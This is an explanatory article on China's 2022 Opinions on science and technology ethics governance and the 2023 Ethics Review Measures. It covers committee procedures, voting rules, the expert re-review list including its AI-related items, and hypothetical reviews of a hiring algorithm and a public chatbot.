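# China's science and technology ethics rules: the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 Ethics Review Measures

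## From the gene-edited babies case to the 2022 Opinions

China's science and technology ethics rules rest on two documents. The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the State Council, China's central government, set out the policy in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), or the 2022 Opinions. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology (2023) and nine other bodies turned that policy into a procedure with the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, or the 2023 Measures, which took effect on 1 December 2023. The rules matter for AI because they include it with life science and medicine among the fields in which universities, institutes and companies must have a committee to review the ethics of their own projects.

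### Ethics review before 2018

Ethics review is a check on a research project before it starts. The researcher submits a plan to a committee, which asks what could happen to the people or animals in the study, whether participants understand what they are agreeing to, and whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. Americans call such a committee an institutional review board (IRB). *Performance of IRBs in China*, a survey of committee staff and researchers, defines it as an independent body that protects the rights, safety and well-being of human subjects. The committee normally belongs to the hospital or university where the research takes place.

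Ethics review by committee comes from medicine. Huang (2024), in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees*, traces it from the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, to the 1975 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, in which the World Medical Association asked researchers to submit their protocols to an independent committee. In China, a medical ethics society proposed hospital committees in 1994. In 2003 the drug regulator made them compulsory for institutions running drug trials, according to *Knowledge and attitudes of Chinese medical postgraduates toward research ethics*. In 2016 the health authorities ordered every medical institution doing biomedical research on people to set up its own committee.

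There was much less ethics oversight outside medicine. Laboratories that used animals had welfare committees, but these varied in rigour. A government expert committee had published AI governance principles in June 2019, but nobody was responsible for applying them to individual projects. Two days after the 2022 Opinions came out, Yi Zeng, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of that committee, wrote in *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022) that AI research and development had "no clear review system at different levels".

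### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to produce twin girls immune to HIV. The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) reports that investigators found He had organised a team from June 2016, forged ethics review documents through other parties, and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. A Shenzhen court put the number of babies at three. On 30 December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, according to Zhang's *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (2019).

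He Jiankui had posted an ethics form online that appeared to carry the approval of a private hospital, Shenzhen HarMoniCare. The hospital denied any part in the study and said it did not understand the form, according to Caixin's *Investigation Launched Into Baby DNA Editing Claims* (2018). The hospital's ethics committee had never registered with the city's health authorities, according to a press report in GMWatch's *China confirms birth of gene edited babies*.

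Some accounts don't treat the approval as a plain forgery. In an expert discussion published in *Research ethics* (Jia, 2020), Jia said the hospital's board had approved the work without knowing enough about genome editing. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, write that the institutional committee broke the rules. The official investigation and the court both found forgery, which is the better-supported account. The weakness is much the same either way. One document from one institution's committee was enough, and no outsider routinely checked whether that committee had met or could judge the science.

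Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist who took part in Jia's discussion, said that China had left approval to the institution's committee alone, although some committees were far more capable than others. Zhai said the government would now also send medium- and high-risk research to a provincial or even a ministerial committee. Zhai also blamed gaps between the separate rules of the science, education and health ministries. A second review cannot catch a researcher who never submits the project, however, and Duan Weiwen, a philosopher in the same discussion, conceded that a national committee could not close every loophole.

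### The national Commission and the 2021 law

The institutional response began with the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. Sources date its founding to 2019 or 2020, partly because they count from different events. A Party reform committee approved the plan for the commission on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019). A month later, the government had still released no details, according to Wang's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019). *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) dates the commission's establishment to October 2019. CSIS's *China Adopts Biotechnology Regulation, Amid Authoritarianism Concerns* gives a launch date of July 2019, which is when the plan was approved. Zhang's *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (2026)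 gives 2020 in one passage and 2019 in another. Most of the evidence fits approval in July 2019 and establishment in October 2019. The 2020 date may refer to when the commission started work, though Zhang does not explain it.

The Commission has three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI. It sits under the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that decides national science strategy. Zhang describes it as an academic and professional expert committee and concludes that ethical supervision in China still relies mainly on self-discipline. But its approval carries some weight with the ministries. In February 2023, the National Health Commission and three other departments issued new rules for medical ethics review, the *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), with a covering notice recording that the ethics Commission had deliberated on the text and passed it.

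Legislation followed on both embryo editing and research in general. Under criminal law, anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo can face up to seven years in prison since March 2021, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (Xue and Shang, 2022). In December 2021, the legislature revised the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which covers research more broadly. Huang notes that the revised law provides for a national ethics commission and a system of ethics review, and Xue and Shang add that the science ministry is to enter violators in a database of serious breaches of research integrity. The revised law and the 2022 Opinions are the stated basis for the 2023 Measures, according to Article 1 of the Chinese text, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology, 2023).

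### From the 2021 draft to the final text

On 28 July 2021, a department of China's Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft for comment, titled *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The final version came out on 20 March 2022. It has a similar structure and the same five principles, but several of the changes are substantial.

| Point | Draft, July 2021 | Final text, March 2022 |
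|---|---|---|
| Governance requirements | Four | Five; the new one is compliance with laws and regulations |
| National Commission | The "highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination | Guides, coordinates and promotes the system; the word "highest" is gone |
| Projects that need a committee's approval | Those with high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals | All those involving humans or laboratory animals |
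| List of high-risk activities | Officials should study the idea | The Commission must draw up the list, and organisations must register the activities |
| Outside experts to check reviews of high-risk work | No provision | Competent departments must set up a mechanism |
| Bans on violators | For a period or permanently, from public funding and from the research itself | For a period, from publicly funded work |
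| Legislative research | "Key areas", no date | Life sciences, medicine and AI, during 2021–2025 |

The final text places more requirements on organisations before a project begins than the draft did, while the penalties it sets out for individuals afterwards are somewhat weaker. It also adds an outside check on high-risk work, which is its most direct response to the He case.

### What the 2022 Opinions require

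The five governance requirements are instructions to officials about how to run the system. "Ethics first" means preventing problems at the source and building ethics into a project from beginning to end. Compliance with laws and regulations includes building up the legal system faster. "Agile governance" means watching for new risks and adjusting the rules quickly. The remaining two requirements are to base the system on China's national conditions and to cooperate openly with other countries.

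The five ethical principles concern the research itself:

- **Advance human wellbeing.** Research should serve economic and social progress, people's livelihoods and the environment.
- **Respect the right to life.** Researchers should avoid harm to physical and mental health as far as possible, respect dignity and privacy, and guarantee participants the right to know and to choose. Rules on laboratory animals come under this heading too.
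- **Persist in fairness and justice.** Researchers should respect religious and cultural differences and prevent discrimination.
- **Rationally control risks.** They should assess uncertainty objectively, prevent misuse, and avoid endangering social, public, biological and ecological security.
- **Maintain openness and transparency.** Stakeholders and the public should have a reasonable part, and organisations should disclose work that raises major ethical issues.

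The five principles in the 2022 Opinions are broad enough that two committees could apply them to the same AI system and disagree, but Article 3 of the 2023 Measures repeats all five as principles that research must follow. Zeng said AI had the furthest to go on the right to know and to choose, especially in applications that use personal data.

The system operates at four levels. The Commission guides and coordinates. The science ministry runs its secretariat, and the Commission's other member bodies write norms and supervise within their own fields. Provincial authorities and the ministries in charge of each industry, known as the competent departments, govern ethics in their own region or sector and report regularly to the Commission. The organisations that do the research, including companies, bear the main responsibility. Those working in life sciences, medicine, AI or other ethically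 sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee and give it the means to work independently; others do so according to their circumstances. The rules for these committees came later, in the 2023 Measures. The 2022 Opinions also called for a national society for science and technology ethics, which was founded in 2026.

Under the 2022 Opinions, every research activity needs an ethical risk assessment or a review. Committee approval is compulsory only for work involving humans or laboratory animals, and an organisation that cannot form a committee must commission another organisation's. This left a gap for AI, because a company training a model had to have a committee, but the Opinions did not clearly require that committee's approval for a project without human participants. The 2023 Measures addressed this by extending review to work that does not directly involve people or animals but may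 create risks for health, the environment or public order.

The Opinions set stricter rules for high-risk activities. They required the Commission to draw up a list of these activities, which was eventually attached to the 2023 Measures and has seven items. Anyone carrying out a high-risk activity must register it, and the competent departments must have experts check the result of the ethics review. International projects must pass review in each partner's country, and high-risk ones also need the expert check. Government-funded programmes must supervise ethics at every stage, from the call for proposals to final acceptance.

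Organisations investigate violations by their own staff in the first instance; when the organisation itself or its head is under suspicion, the authority above it takes over. The 2022 Opinions name these sanctions for the person responsible:

- an order to correct or stop the work
- recovery of funding
- loss of awards and honours
- cancellation of professional certifications
- a ban of limited length on taking part in government-funded research

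Public servants and Party members also face discipline through their own channels, and suspected crimes go to the courts. The text sets no fines and no fixed lengths for the bans. Several of these penalties would have little effect on a large AI company that takes no state money.

The Opinions said that during the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021 to 2025), the authorities would "focus on strengthening legislative research" on ethics in life sciences, medicine and AI, and turn important norms into laws "in a timely fashion". This committed them to studying an AI ethics law within that period, but not to passing one.

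### What force "Opinions" have

"Opinions" are official policy documents, not statutes, in which the leadership tells lower levels of government what to do. Xue and Shang write that normative documents of the State Council and ministries have no legal effect of their own, yet they call the 2022 Opinions the most important guiding document for research ethics in their field. The Opinions still matter because the notice that accompanied them required all regions and departments to implement them, and officials who answer to the Party and the State Council have strong reason to comply. The Opinions affect companies and researchers later, once a ministry writes rules, a funder changes its conditions or the legislature amends a law. They provide for sanctions "in accordance with law", so the sanctions depend on powers granted by other rules.

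The title changed from "Guiding Opinions" in the draft to "Opinions" in the final version. The translators at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University that published both texts in English, say this lowered the document's authority, but they don't explain why "Opinions" rank lower. The title may be a poor guide to the document's authority, since the draft came from one department of one ministry, while the final text carries the names of the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Several duties also became firmer in the final version.

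### Protection or innovation

One can read the 2022 Opinions as protecting people and society. Research must as far as possible "avoid causing harm or potential threats to people's physical safety", and nobody may carry out or fund work that violates the ethical requirements. Chinese scholars who study the life sciences tend to read the Opinions this way. Xue and Shang find in them a precautionary principle that oversight should come first where a technology carries moral risks and society has reached no consensus. Peng and colleagues see a wider policy shift after 2018, from favouring pressing ahead to favouring caution.

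The other reading is based on the opening paragraphs, where the stated aims include "a high-level of S&T self-reliance" and the first instruction is to "persist in and strengthen the Party's centralized and unified leadership in S&T work". The 2021 draft included the aim of self-reliance but not the sentence on Party leadership. In Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022), Wang Zhigang, then science minister, also described the Opinions as strong support for self-reliance. On this view, ethics review is a way to keep Chinese science respectable and under control so that it can continue to grow fast.

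The text supports both readings, and the 2022 Opinions treat the two aims as compatible, calling for "unifying innovation promotion and risk prevention." This was a change of attitude from the one Duan had described in Jia's discussion, where he complained that some Chinese scientists and policymakers still regarded looser ethics as a competitive advantage. The 2022 Opinions have no rule for a project that is both risky and strategically valuable. They explain "ethics first" in terms of starting early, and never state that ethics should prevail over other goals. Zeng welcomed the document and wanted AI ethics committees as soon as possible, but he thought it debatable whether low-risk AI projects needed full review and suggested that a simple filing system might be enough for them.

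## How an ethics committee reviews a project under the 2023 Measures

The 2023 Measures specify who sits on an ethics committee, what an applicant must submit, how many votes a project needs, and what obligations the organisation has to the government after the review.

### From the April draft to the final text

The science ministry released a draft on 4 April 2023 and took comments until 3 May, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). The final text is dated 7 September 2023, came out on 8 October and took effect on 1 December. Under the draft, the rules would have taken effect on the day of promulgation, so the later start date gave organisations almost eight weeks to prepare.

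Ten bodies issued the Measures: the ministries of science, education, industry and agriculture, the National Health Commission, the Chinese Academies of Sciences, Social Sciences and Engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to the covering notice that the Ministry of Science and Technology published with the text, the Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the Measures. No article deals with military research, although a military body helped issue them. For matters involving national security or state secrets, Article 3 refers to existing laws. According to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), the official aim was to fix unclear responsibilities and irregular procedures in ethics review.

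The procedure hardly changed between the draft and the final Measures. The draft, available in English as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), already had the seven-member committee, the two-thirds vote and the 30-day limit. The ministries lengthened the test for data and algorithms and dropped a check on how researchers planned to publish their results. They also let a ministry's own ethics rules take precedence if they "conform to the spirit" of the Measures, whereas the draft required those rules to be at least as strict. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), thinks this gives ministries more freedom to decide how strict reviews in their field should be.

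### Which projects need a review

Article 2 covers four classes of scientific and technological activity:

- work with human participants, including tests, surveys and observation, and work that uses human biological samples or personal data
- work with laboratory animals
- work that involves neither directly but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
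- anything else for which laws or national rules demand an ethics review

The first class is wider than it sounds. It includes training a model on customer records, even if the team never meets a customer. The third class covers AI work with no human subjects, such as a text generator that a company trains on public documents but that could spread false news widely online. The wording is very open, since the Measures don't define "public order" and Article 52 circularly defines an ethical risk as one "identified from an ethical perspective".

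According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, the fourth class includes at least the older internet regulations on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters media). Both already required providers to have a system for ethics review.

In practice the organisation decides whether its own project falls into one of these classes. Researchers must assess the risk of every project, using a method that their committee has written. The project leader must apply for a review only if the assessment puts the project within Article 2. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review*, point out that such methods are scarce and that risk is hard to quantify. The only model they cite is the drug regulator's guidance on weighing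 the benefits and risks of new medicines, which would be little help to a software company.

### Who must have a committee

One sentence in Article 4 determines whether an AI company must set up a committee, and the English translations make it look as if the rule changed after 2022. The English text of the CCP Central Committee and State Council's 2022 Opinions places the duty on organisations active in life sciences, medicine or AI "or whose research involves sensitive S&T ethics areas". The English version of the final rules, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), joins these two conditions with "and" instead of "or".

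The sentence in the Chinese text of the Opinions is word for word the same as in Article 4, and it contains neither conjunction. It names organisations working in life sciences, medicine, AI and similar fields, then adds the condition that their research involves ethically sensitive fields. The more natural reading is that both parts must be true. Jiang (2023) also reads it this way in the China Daily report *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. On this reading, neither document strictly requires an AI company to form a committee if its research stays out of sensitive fields.

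The exemption is of little use because the Measures don't define a sensitive field. Han Kun regrets the omission, since the whole duty to set up an ethics committee depends on the term. Zhong Lun simply tells AI companies that they have a legal obligation to set one up. It also reports that a working committee had become a vital criterion in algorithm filing, the separate process by which online services register their algorithms with the internet regulator. A company that needs to file therefore has a practical reason to set up a committee, whether or not Article 4 requires one.

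The 2022 Opinions required organisations without an ethics committee to commission another organisation's committee to review their projects. The 2023 Measures extend this duty to organisations whose own committee is not capable of doing the review, and to researchers who have no employer. (The English translation mistranslates this last case as organisations with no personnel.) Zhou and colleagues note that independent researchers previously had to affiliate with an institution before they could start.

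### From application to decision

A committee has at least seven members, with a chair and deputy chairs. The members must include experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. In ethnic autonomous areas, at least one member must know local conditions. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again.

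The project leader submits the research plan, its likely ethical risks and measures to control them, an emergency plan, the team's experience and ethics training, the sources of funding and data, any conflicts of interest, consent forms, and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If papers are missing, it must list them all together. It also decides whether the project is on the re-review list. If it is, outside experts must check the committee's opinion before the committee can give final approval.

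At least five members must attend the meeting, and they must come from the different categories that make up the committee. They can question the applicant and invite outside advisers, who have no vote. The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or reject it with reasons. Each decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

Approval under the 2023 Measures can require fewer votes than in medicine. The February 2023 rules for medical research require the votes of more than half of *all* members, as Zhou and colleagues explain, which means eight votes on a committee of 15. Under the 2023 Measures, the same committee could meet with five members and approve a project with four votes. Zhou and colleagues see the change as a concession to small and newly formed committees outside medicine, which might otherwise struggle to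 reach a decision.

The committee generally has 30 calendar days from accepting the application, and if it needs longer it must name a new deadline. An applicant who disagrees can appeal in writing, but only to the same committee, which must decide again if the grounds are sufficient. The draft called that second decision final, and although the finished text omits the word, it creates no higher body to appeal to.

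### The test for data and algorithms

Every project must have scientific and social value, risks that are reasonable for its benefits, and workable plans for controlling those risks. Article 15 adds criteria for particular types of research. Studies with people need fair recruitment, proper consent, compensation for injury and special protection for vulnerable groups. Animal studies must replace, reduce and refine the use of animals.

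For data and algorithms, Article 15(5) requires the committee to check that:

- the collection, storage and use of data, and any new data technology, comply with national rules on data security and personal information
- the plans for monitoring data security and handling a breach are appropriate
- the design, implementation and application of algorithms, models and systems follow principles such as fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability
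- they also meet the relevant national requirements, a condition missing from the English translation
- the ethical risk assessment and emergency plans are reasonable
- the measures to protect users' rights are comprehensive

The draft had only the first three, in a shorter form, and applied the principles only to research and development. The final version also covers how the system is applied and the rights of its users, so a committee must look beyond how a team built its model.

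The data requirements refer to laws that a committee can look up, but the principles are much harder to apply. Article 15 doesn't define fairness, set an acceptable error rate or explain how much of a model's reasoning a developer must be able to show.

### An example: testing a hiring algorithm

Suppose a company has built an algorithm that ranks job applicants and wants to test it on data from people applying for its own jobs. The project uses personal data, so it belongs to the first class and needs a review. The project leader assesses the risks and submits the plan, the source of the data and the consent form for applicants.

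Five of the committee's seven members attend, including a lawyer and someone from a local university. Under Article 15(5), they might ask whether the algorithm learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, whether a rejected applicant can find out why, whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking, and what the company will do if the data leaks.

Two-thirds of five is 3.33, so the project needs four votes to pass. If three members vote to approve and two vote against, the project is neither approved nor rejected, because a rejection also needs four votes. The Measures have no rule for breaking the deadlock. The members would probably look for a compromise. Four of them might agree to approve the test on condition that the company removes photographs and ages from the data and leaves every hiring decision to a person.

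The committee must then look at the project again, generally within 12 months, and can suspend or end it. If the company later wants the algorithm to reject candidates automatically, this changes the risks, and the project leader must report it promptly. The committee then reassesses the risks and, if necessary, starts a new review. The Measures are less clear about what happens once the test is over and the product is on sale. They apply to research, technology development and "other S&T activities", and do not distinguish between developing a system and running it as an ordinary business.

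### Simplified and emergency reviews

Two shorter routes exist alongside the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary | Simplified | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | By default | Minimal risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up where nothing major has changed | Public emergencies |
| Who reviews | At least five members, at a meeting | At least two members whom the chair picks | Members with expertise in the field, or outside advisers if there are none |
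| Time limit | Generally 30 days | No separate limit | Generally 72 hours |
| Follow-up | Generally at least every 12 months | The committee can adjust the frequency | Closer supervision, with no separate interval |

"Minimal" risk means the ordinary risk of daily life or of a health check-up. This definition works for a blood test but is hard to apply to software. The hiring company could argue that its test is no riskier than an ordinary job application, at least while recruiters never see the ranking. That argument would be much weaker if the ranking affected who got the job.

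A project on the simplified route goes back to the ordinary procedure if either of the two committee members reviewing it has doubts, disagrees with the other, reaches a negative opinion or asks for a meeting. The two members can therefore approve a project on their own but can't reject one. The simplified route is the closest the Measures come to Yi Zeng's idea of a simple filing system for low-risk AI, although members still have to review each application.

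Committees must write their emergency procedure in advance and train for it. The 72 hours for an emergency review include any expert re-review, which normally has a separate 30 days. Article 39 forbids anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid a review or lower its standards.

### Registration, complaints and penalties

An organisation must register its committee on the national registration platform within 30 days of setting it up, giving the members, charter and working rules. By 31 March each year it must also file a report on the committee's work in the previous year. A project needs its own registration only if it involves an activity on the re-review list. The government can therefore see that the hiring company has a committee and roughly what the committee did last year, but may never see its decision on the algorithm.

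Anyone may complain about a breach to the organisation or to the competent department. As under the 2022 Opinions, the organisation investigates its own staff first, and the authority above it investigates the organisation. If an organisation has no such authority, as with many private companies, the provincial science department organises the investigation. For government-funded projects, the body that manages the funding organises it.

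Article 47 lists the main offences: obtaining approval by fraud, forging approval documents, starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and obstructing a review. Article 48 covers committee members who help with falsification, do favours or neglect their duties. Neither article sets a fine, and both leave punishment to whichever agency has jurisdiction under other laws.

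The most relevant of these is probably Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which Han Kun quotes. It applies to research that violates ethics, among other things. Authorities first order the offender to put things right, and can also stop the work, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can publicise the violation and temporarily bar the offender from publicly funded research and from applying for related licences. Unlike most of the sanctions in the 2022 Opinions, confiscation and the licence ban could hurt a company that takes no state money. The article doesn't mention skipping a review, so an authority that wanted to punish a company for that alone would have to treat the missing approval as an ethics violation.

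### Can an organisation's own committee be independent?

The organisation appoints the committee, pays for its staff and office, and decides whether to reappoint its members. When a company has spent a year building a product, its committee knows the company wants approval.

The Measures contain several safeguards. The organisation must take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently. The committee must include outsiders, and members must declare conflicts of interest and step aside. Members who help falsify an application face punishment. The two-thirds rule is also a safeguard, because two members of a five-person committee can block a project.

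The Measures set no minimum number of members from outside the institution, so one in seven is enough. If five members meet and only one is an outsider, the four employees can approve the project without that person's vote. No article bars a senior manager from chairing the committee or protects members from removal if they vote against a favoured project. The committee writes its own conflict-of-interest rules. It must publish its procedures but not its decisions, which makes it hard for anyone outside the institution to notice a pattern of easy approvals.

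Some evidence supports this worry. Zhou and colleagues write that before the Measures, committees often just stamped applications so that researchers could meet funding deadlines, and that some organisations avoided forming a committee even though they knew they should have one. In this account, committees did give way to pressure, but it came more from grant deadlines than from commercial interests. Zhou and colleagues suggest regional committees for small institutes, while Article 4 says only that officials should "explore" regional and professional review centres.

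In-house review also has advantages. Colleagues understand the technology and can check on a project while it is running, and no central office could review every project that uses personal data. Hospitals have worked this way for decades. The safeguards should work reasonably well when a single member has a personal stake in a project, but they are much weaker when the whole organisation shares that stake, as when a company wants to launch a product. The Measures require an outside check before such a project starts only if the activity is on the re-review list.

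## The list of activities that need a second review by outside experts

The re-review list is an appendix to the 2023 Measures. In plain words, its seven items are:

1. research on synthesising new species that could greatly affect human life and health, values or the environment
2. research that puts human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and grows them into animals in the womb
3. basic research that changes the nuclear DNA, or the laws of inheritance, of human reproductive cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation
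4. clinical studies of brain-computer interfaces that doctors implant to treat neurological or mental illness
5. development of systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
6. development of algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and channel social awareness
7. development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

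Article 25 gives only a general test for inclusion, which is whether an emerging activity may create fairly large ethical risks. Zhou and colleagues write that the choice of this first batch took account of the likelihood, type, reach and severity of the risks. Zhong Lun adds how mature and controllable the technology is and whether the activity is necessary, but gives no source for these criteria.

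The item on embryos covers only basic research. Implanting a gene-edited embryo, as He Jiankui did, is now a crime, so no panel could approve it.

### The three items that reach AI

None of the three items that cover AI uses the term "artificial intelligence". They describe a system by its effect on people or the setting where it is used, whatever its technology.

The human-machine item is the hardest to interpret. Its Chinese term, 人机融合系统, means a system that fuses human and machine. A headset that reads brain signals and adjusts the wearer's mood would fit. A companion chatbot can also strongly affect a lonely user's emotions, but typing messages to a program hardly counts as fusion. The Measures define neither "fusion" nor a "strong" effect, so a cautious committee could still decide that the item covers the chatbot.

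The public-opinion item is narrower in Chinese than in English. The English translation of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's text refers to the ability to mobilise public opinion "or" channel social awareness. The Chinese original joins the two abilities with 和, which normally means "and", so the more natural reading is that a system needs both. A news-feed algorithm with millions of users probably has both abilities, while a spelling checker has neither. Search engines and chatbots are harder to classify.

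The autonomy item would cover software that drives a car or sets a patient's drug dose without a person confirming each decision. The hiring algorithm from the previous section would probably stay off the list even if it rejected candidates automatically, because a rejection doesn't endanger anyone's safety or health. The Chinese text is broader than the English because it adds 等 ("and so on") after the safety and health risks, so the item could also cover similar settings.

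These three items read the same in English in the April 2023 draft, which AGORA reproduces. The ministries widened the item on embryos, which in the draft covered changes to nuclear genetic material but not to the laws of inheritance. The draft called the appendix a list of "high-risk" activities, as the 2022 Opinions had, while the final text calls it a list of activities that require re-review. The general test for inclusion stayed the same, but a company that registers a project no longer has to describe it as high-risk.

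### How the expert re-review works

An organisation applies to the competent department for expert review only after its own ethics committee has approved a listed project. It sends the department the original application papers and the committee's opinion.

The competent department then sets up a panel of scientists with high standing in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. The English translation seems to require at least five scientists plus the other experts, but the Chinese text requires at least five panel members in total.

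Members of an ethics committee cannot re-review a project that their committee has already reviewed. The draft barred them only from re-reviewing their own employer's projects, so members of a committee that reviewed another organisation's project could have served as the experts re-reviewing it. The final text doesn't expressly exclude other employees of the organisation whose project is under review, but experts must declare any direct interest and follow the rules on recusal.

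The panel examines the committee's opinion rather than repeating the review. It checks whether the opinion complies with the law, national rules and ethics requirements, and whether it is reasonable. An opinion is reasonable if its assessment of the risks and precautions is full and takes into account "the requirements of technology development" and the actual state of Chinese science. The panel can therefore give weight to China's technological needs, although the Measures don't specify how much. Zhou and colleagues note that comparable bodies in the EU, Britain and the United States review high-risk research directly, and that the outcome can affect its funding.

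A panel can only agree or disagree, and either decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all its experts, not just those present. A panel of five therefore needs four votes, so if one expert is absent, the other four must all vote the same way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that panels should also be able to agree with conditions or after changes, but Article 30 doesn't provide for this. A panel that wants one more safeguard must either disagree or get the committee to amend its opinion first.

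The competent department generally replies within 30 days of receiving the application. The committee then issues the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. A refusal by the panel works as a veto, because Article 47 makes it an offence to carry out a listed activity that has not passed re-review. The Measures provide no appeal against the panel. Together with the committee's own 30 days, the procedure can take about two months even without extensions.

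After approval, the organisation has 30 days to register the project on the national registration platform, along with its plan and the results of both reviews. The committee must generally review the project again at least every six months, rather than every 12. A major change in the risks requires the project to go through both reviews again. The draft included a sentence barring work until the project had passed both reviews. The final text omits it, but going beyond the approved scope is still an offence.

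### The exemption for activities the state already regulates

Under Article 34, a listed activity does not need re-review by outside experts if the state already controls it through administrative approval or similar measures, and those controls cover ethics. This avoids two government checks on the same question. The organisation's committee must still review the project, and the duties to register the activity and follow it up every six months also appear to apply, because it stays on the list.

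The clearest cases for the exemption are medical. In its 2023 article on the final text, Han Kun expects the exemption to cover clinical trials and work with human genetic resources that need state approval, but says the exact scope will depend on how the rules are applied. A brain implant trial could qualify on this reading.

For AI, the closest equivalent is algorithm filing. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on deep synthesis in January 2023. Both require providers to file their algorithms if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation. Article 7 of each contains the ethics review duty that Zhong Lun pointed out.

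The filing test closely resembles the public-opinion item on the list, but it uses "or" where the list uses "and", so a service might have to be filed without being on the list. Filing also applies to services, while the list applies to research and development, so a model still in the laboratory could be on the list before there is any service to file.

Whether filing qualifies for the exemption depends partly on the wording of Article 34. Filing is registration, not approval, but the article also covers other regulatory measures. In the English translation, ethics must be "a condition for approval and part of the regulatory content". The Chinese separates these two phrases with an enumeration comma, which can mean "and" or "or". If both conditions must hold, filing probably doesn't qualify, because it involves no approval. If one is enough, filing might qualify through the ethics duties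 in Article 7 of the internet rules.

Filing may also not be enough because an internet regulator can confirm that a company has an ethics committee without examining the committee's opinion on a particular model, which re-review is meant to do. Han Kun's 2023 article doesn't mention filing as a ground for exemption, and the internet regulator was not among the ten bodies that issued the Measures. In 2023, a company therefore could not safely assume that filing would replace re-review. The 2026 AI Measures later reworded the exemption.

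### An example: a public chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a private company in Hangzhou is developing a general chatbot for the public. It trains the model partly on users' conversations, so the project involves personal data and needs an ordinary review.

The company's own committee must decide whether the chatbot is on the list. If millions of people ask it about politics and the news, its answers could influence what they believe, and it could also write persuasive posts in bulk. But it talks to one person at a time and does not choose what the public sees. The Measures set no number of users or test of persuasiveness that would settle the question.

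The public-opinion item probably covers this chatbot, because a general model can discuss any political subject with a very large audience. A bot that only tracks parcels would be much easier to exclude. Tan and Sun, in *China: Latest rules impacting AI use*, consider a similar question, whether a company's research is "sensitive" enough to require a committee, and recommend setting one up instead of relying on the argument that the work isn't sensitive. The same caution would favour treating the chatbot as listed.

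Under the Measures, the "local or relevant" competent department arranges the second review, which could mean the authority Zhejiang province has designated or a ministry in Beijing. Han Kun, commenting on the draft in April 2023, found the division of supervision unclear and thought ministries might take priority in their own industries. Zhou and colleagues write that provincial departments usually set up the panels, so the company would most likely apply to the province. The 2026 AI Measures later confirmed this for private companies.

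The company has no filing to support its claim to the exemption until it offers a service and files its algorithm. After that, whether the exemption applies depends on how Article 34 is read, which is disputed. It would be sensible for the company to ask the provincial authority before development begins and get the answer in writing.

The company may update the model every few weeks, but an update needs another re-review only if it changes the ethical risks in a major way. The committee again judges this first. Better grammar would not require a re-review, but a feature that remembers users' political opinions and adapts its answers to them probably would. If the company let the chatbot set medicine doses by itself, the autonomy item on the list would also apply.

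### Is the list too vague or too narrow?

The vague wording matters more because the company makes the first decision. If its committee finds the chatbot is on the list, the company must wait about 30 more days, complete an extra registration and undergo more frequent follow-up. If the committee finds it isn't, nothing happens unless somebody complains or an official asks. Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report listed projects, since some deliberately avoid review and others are poorly managed. They also warn that panels without common standards could reach different decisions, so that risky projects pass and acceptable ones fail.

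Zhao (2025), in *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System*, finds the same ambiguity in the scope, standards and procedures of AI ethics review generally. Zhao proposes that regulators use review results together with security risk assessments when they decide what measures to take. This would bring ethics review closer to the system for internet services, but a company still would not know whether its model is covered by the list. A fixed threshold would make this clear, but one based on user numbers, for example, would miss a very persuasive model with a small audience.

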